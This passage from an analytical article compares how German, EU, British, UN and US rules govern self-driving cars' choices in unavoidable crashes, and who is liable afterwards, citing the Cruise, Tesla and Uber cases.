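- Rule 9 bans distinctions by personal features and bans "offsetting" victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

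The Commission has doubts about rule 7 where property damage could injure people, as with an oil spill. It also ranks highly developed animals above property as long as nobody can get hurt. A car should therefore scrape a fence to spare a deer, but not if swerving might injure a passenger.

Rule 8 relies on a distinction in German criminal law between whether an act is unlawful and whether the person who committed it is culpable. A driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may find that she was not culpable. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) discusses an example that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel published in 1951. A runaway freight wagon is heading for a passenger train, and a railway official diverts the wagon into a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable.

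Kirchmair thinks the Commission is wrong to treat Welzel's case as a version of the trolley problem. Welzel asked whether a court should punish the official afterwards, whereas a programmer has to know beforehand what the car should do. A court can excuse someone who had seconds to think without permitting anyone else to plan the same act.

Rule 8 states that such judgements can't easily be turned into code, and suggests that an independent public agency should collect lessons from real accidents. Kirchmair wants the law to make these judgements in advance, so that they aren't left to companies or car owners. The agency would be useful, but it could learn only from accidents that had already happened.

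### The hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting follows a February 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court overturned a legal provision that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. It reasoned that the state would be using innocent people as mere instruments for saving others, and it did not accept that the passengers' lives counted for less because they would probably die within minutes anyway. The Commission, whose chair Udo Di Fabio was a former judge of the same court, admits that the ruling is controversial but thinks lawmakers should observe it.

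The Commission could accept a program that minimises the number of victims, as long as it lowers everyone's risk equally, even though steering a car into one pedestrian to save three others looks like the same act on a smaller scale. The difference is that engineers write the software before anyone knows whom it will hurt, and the Commission compared this to vaccination.

Kirchmair notes that the members could not agree on a consistent explanation of rule 9. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy of hitting as few people as possible would lower everyone's yearly risk of dying in traffic from 10 in a million to 9. Everyone would have a reason to welcome the policy in advance. But one day a car following it turns away from three people and kills a fourth, who was in no danger. The vaccination argument supports the policy, but the car's action is wrong under the aircraft ruling.

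The two could be reconciled if software were allowed to reduce the number of victims in any way that didn't redirect the danger to somebody who was safe. It could still brake earlier, slow down near schools and leave cyclists more room. This seems the most sensible way to read rule 9, and it fits the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people.

The Commission left open the case in which several people are already in immediate danger. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it must hit either one person or three in the road ahead. Choosing the course that kills the fewest people would seem reasonable to the Commission, but its members reached no consensus and asked for further studies. Their hesitation is understandable, since the passengers on the hijacked plane were also in immediate danger, and the court still refused to let the state sacrifice them.

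### The passenger and the cliff

The Commission also imagines a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or stay on the road and risk killing the children. In an automated car, the programmer makes that decision for the person inside. Even if most people would call the choice right, someone else has decided whether she dies, and the Commission worries about the state prescribing such choices.

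It concludes that the law must not oblige car users to sacrifice themselves, and that protecting oneself is not automatically less important than protecting innocent people. But the car may not save a passenger at the expense of someone uninvolved. It could therefore stay in its lane and brake instead of driving over the cliff, but it could not swerve into a man on the pavement to save its passenger. The same limits apply to Kauppinen's driver, who may perhaps refuse to drive into the ravine but may not steer towards a sunbather.

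The conclusion depends on who counts as uninvolved. The man on the pavement clearly does. If the children in the road also count as uninvolved, hitting them to spare the passenger looks like the sacrifice that rule 9 forbids. If everyone on the road is involved in its risks, rule 9 protects cyclists and people at crossings much less than it first appears to. A child in the back seat is inside the car but did nothing to create the risk, so where someone sits can't determine whether they are involved.

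### What Germany made binding

Parliament turned only part of this into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, covers cars that drive themselves without a driver in approved operating areas. The Library of Congress (2021) lists an accident-avoidance system among the equipment they must have. Under the section's second paragraph, that system must:

- be designed to avoid and reduce damage;
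- take account of the importance of different legal interests if harm to one or another is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority;
- provide for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" if danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

The first half of rule 9 and the main idea of rule 7 are therefore binding. Section 1e does not include the ban on offsetting, the protection of uninvolved people or the view that passengers need not sacrifice themselves. The number of people in danger is not a personal characteristic, so section 1e does not itself stop a car from steering towards one person to save three. The constitution might prohibit this, but the aircraft ruling concerned soldiers acting for the state, and a court would have to decide how far it applies to a manufacturer's software.

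Kirchmair welcomes parts of the act but thinks it cannot be a model for Europe or the United States because it stops short of fully regulating dilemmas. He argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take measures to save lives, and that this supports minimising harm, potentially even where it means offsetting some lives against others. Parliament set no rule on whether the number of lives at stake should count, which leaves the choice to companies. But to write such a rule into the act, it would have had to settle a question on which its own expert commission could not agree.

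Section 1e is stricter about ordinary traffic rules. The Library of Congress notes that if the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a "minimal risk state", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. A car behind a broken-down van can't decide to cross a solid line, however long the delay, so its planner can't treat the line as a penalty to be weighed against lost time. The car has to stop and involve its technical supervisor, a person who can approve a manoeuvre remotely and must be able to deactivate the car at any time.

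The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026, governs approval and operation. Germany's federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and state authorities approve the area where it may drive. Level 3 cars come under older sections of the act, which have no comparable rule on dilemmas.

### The European Union's rule on people outside

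For fully automated vehicles, EU law goes further than section 1e. Annex II of Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 also bans weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, but it adds that the protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to" the protection of human life inside it. Von Hugo's advice to save the person in the car would break this rule.

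A planner that multiplies its passenger's risk of death by four and leaves a pedestrian's unchanged breaks the rule. A planner that weights the two risks equally complies, and so does one that multiplies only the pedestrian's risk by four, because the regulation does not protect people inside the car from being ranked below people outside it. But a planner with equal weights will sometimes steer the car into a barrier to save a pedestrian, which is hard to reconcile with the Ethics Commission's view that nobody may be made to sacrifice herself. A car that stayed in its lane and braked whenever both lives were at risk might satisfy both the regulation and the Commission, as long as it did so no matter who was in danger.

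The rule refers only to "human life". It clearly covers a choice between two deaths, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a choice between two broken legs. Under another clause, the car's strategy "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users are. To fit the ban on personal characteristics, vulnerability must refer to being on foot or on a bicycle rather than to age or frailty, even though considering age makes injury estimates more accurate.

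Under the regulation, the car must also aim to stop after a crash and then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It can't resume normal driving until its own checks or a human operator confirm that it is safe. It isn't clear that this would have helped the woman in San Francisco, because Cruise's taxi stopped before it dragged her.

Approval authorities or their technical services assess whether a vehicle meets Annex II, using the manufacturer's documents, physical tests and simulation. They could also use simulation to measure how a car ranks its passengers. They would have less evidence after a real crash. The car must record the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, any collision it detects, and the time, position and software version. The list doesn't include the trajectories that the planner rejected.

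So far the rule has applied to few cars, because manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed, and leaves Annex II unchanged. A car travelling at 10 km/h that brakes after a delay of 0.2 seconds can stop in about a metre. The first fully automated vehicles that companies may sell in unlimited numbers are therefore among the least likely to face a dilemma.

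In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an independent group that advised the European Commission instead recommended treating dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. Regulators may not be able to prescribe what a car does in an unavoidable crash, but they can accept its behaviour if it results from distributing risk in a way that improves safety and reduces inequality between groups of road users. The group also wanted cars to adapt to vulnerable road users, who now have to adapt to cars.

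Under this approach, a regulator would look at a whole fleet. If cyclists made up 5 per cent of the traffic around the cars but suffered 20 per cent of the serious injuries, the company would have to explain why and might have to make its cars leave cyclists more room. This covers the small daily risks that Annex II's rule on unavoidable danger misses. A regulator can check for a passenger weight of four before the first car is sold, but it needs years of injury records to see a pattern across a fleet. The group's advice is not binding, but the EU would do well to use both methods.

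### Britain's careful driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those cars. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains how the standard emerged. The Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, considered three versions: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. The fault-based version has the same weakness as Mobileye's safety model, since a car could meet it and still hit a child it might have avoided. In an earlier consultation,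 56 per cent of respondents favoured the competent and careful driver and 39 per cent opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard.

The department argues that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It rejects a higher standard, which nobody has defined and which might delay the cars' introduction. It also rejects a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and collision figures are available only after people have been hurt.

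The draft statement of June 2026 has ten principles. Cars should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
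9. drive themselves only within their design limits;
10. suit the territory where they operate.

Under Principle 3, cars should avoid or minimise harm. Under Principle 6, they should minimise risk to occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". None of the ten principles explains what a car should do when it can protect only one of two people. The draft doesn't rank people above property or ban the use of personal characteristics, and it has no rule on how the number of people at risk should count. It also doesn't settle whether a car may put a passenger before a pedestrian. The comparison with human drivers doesn't fill these gaps, because driving lessons don't cover how to choose whom to hit.

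Principle 6 is more useful for the statistical dilemmas that fleets create. For example, Google's patent describes a car that moves away from lorries and towards small cars. The German and EU rules on unavoidable danger would hardly apply, because no single pass puts anyone in serious danger. Under the British draft, a regulator could ask whether the extra risk to people in small cars is disproportionate. The department would need to define "disproportionate" before a company could design for it.

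Principle 7 mentions children, older adults and disabled people. This needn't conflict with the German ban on using personal characteristics, which applies only when danger to one person or another is unavoidable.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the department will next publish a summary of the responses. The ten principles have no legal force until ministers issue a final statement. Ministers will then have to assess the fleet's performance against that statement every year. The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the regulatory system can deal with it better. That may be reasonable, but ministers will still need an explanation of a car's decisions if they want to know whether it favours its passengers.

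### The United Nations and the United States

Britain wants its standard to match a new United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which requires a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The regulation was still a draft when the consultation opened, and the Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping is much narrower and covers only Level 3 systems.

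The new regulation focuses on how companies prove that their cars are safe. They need a system for managing safety and reporting on cars in use, evidence that their test methods are sound, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car is free from unreasonable risk. None of the requirements the department lists ranks one person's injury against another's, so a company could give more weight to a passenger than to a pedestrian without saying so in its safety case, unless an assessor asked.

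The United States does not belong to the agreement under which Britain and the EU apply UN vehicle regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection. NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before it goes on the road, but it collects crash reports and can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. No federal rule determines whom a car should protect in a dilemma.

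States decide where driverless cars may operate. California requires permits, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise taxi dragged a woman. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Otherwise, the duty of reasonable care applies, and D'Amato and colleagues derived their principles from it. A jury can consider details that no legislature foresaw, but only after an injury. If a company settles, people outside it may never learn how its software made the choice.

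| Regime | How it ranks harm | May the car prefer its passengers? | How authorities test compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission (advice) | People, then higher animals, then property; no offsetting or use of personal features | Not at the expense of uninvolved people, but they need not sacrifice themselves | No test |
| Germany, section 1e | Human life first; no weighting by personal characteristics | No rule | Federal approval of the vehicle, state approval of the operating area |
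| EU, Annex II | Human life first; no weighting by personal characteristics | No, where life is at stake | Documents, physical tests and simulation |
| Britain (draft) | Minimise harm; no disproportionate increase for any group | No rule | Authorisation, then yearly assessment of the fleet |
| UN (draft in June 2026) | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | No rule among the listed requirements | Safety management, safety case and tests |
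| United States | No federal ranking; reasonable care under state law | No specific rule | Self-certification, crash reports, recalls and lawsuits |

### Who pays for a programmed choice

People injured by an automated car usually care more about who will pay than about the ranking in its software. In Germany, the car's registered keeper is liable even if nobody was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. A pedestrian can therefore get compensation without proving anything about the car's planning software. The liability limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million if the car was driving itself, twice the usual amount.

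The injured pedestrian may also have a claim against the manufacturer. The Ethics Commission compares collision-avoidance software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to prevent it. The comparison works less well for a programmed choice than for a sensor that fails despite careful testing, because the airbag kills by malfunctioning, while the planner may injure the pedestrian by doing exactly what its designers intended.

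A new EU directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Under the directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A pedestrian could use this presumption against a manufacturer whose driverless car ranked her life below its passenger's, provided she could get the evidence. The directive also protects a manufacturer if the defect results from following the law. If a car hits an elderly man because it ignored his age, as Annex II requires, the company has a good defence.

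In Britain, the insurer first pays anyone harmed by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives itself. The company that obtained the car's authorisation is accountable to the regulator.

These protections mostly disappear in a Level 2 car, where the human remains the driver. German rules for Level 3 let drivers look away from the road under certain conditions, but according to a document published by the Bundestag, looking away can still count as negligence in a car with only driver assistance. At Level 3, German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless she shows otherwise, for example by showing that the system never asked her to take over. For this reason, the Ethics Commission wanted cars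 to record who was in control. It also wanted the car to keep control in an emergency if there is no time to hand over.

American courts can divide the blame for a crash between the driver and the carmaker. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, ran through a junction in Florida and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict.

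Criminal prosecutors have been less willing to charge anyone other than the person in the driver's seat. Prosecutors in Arizona found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber over the death in Tempe. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, but she did not help decide that the software should wait one second before braking.
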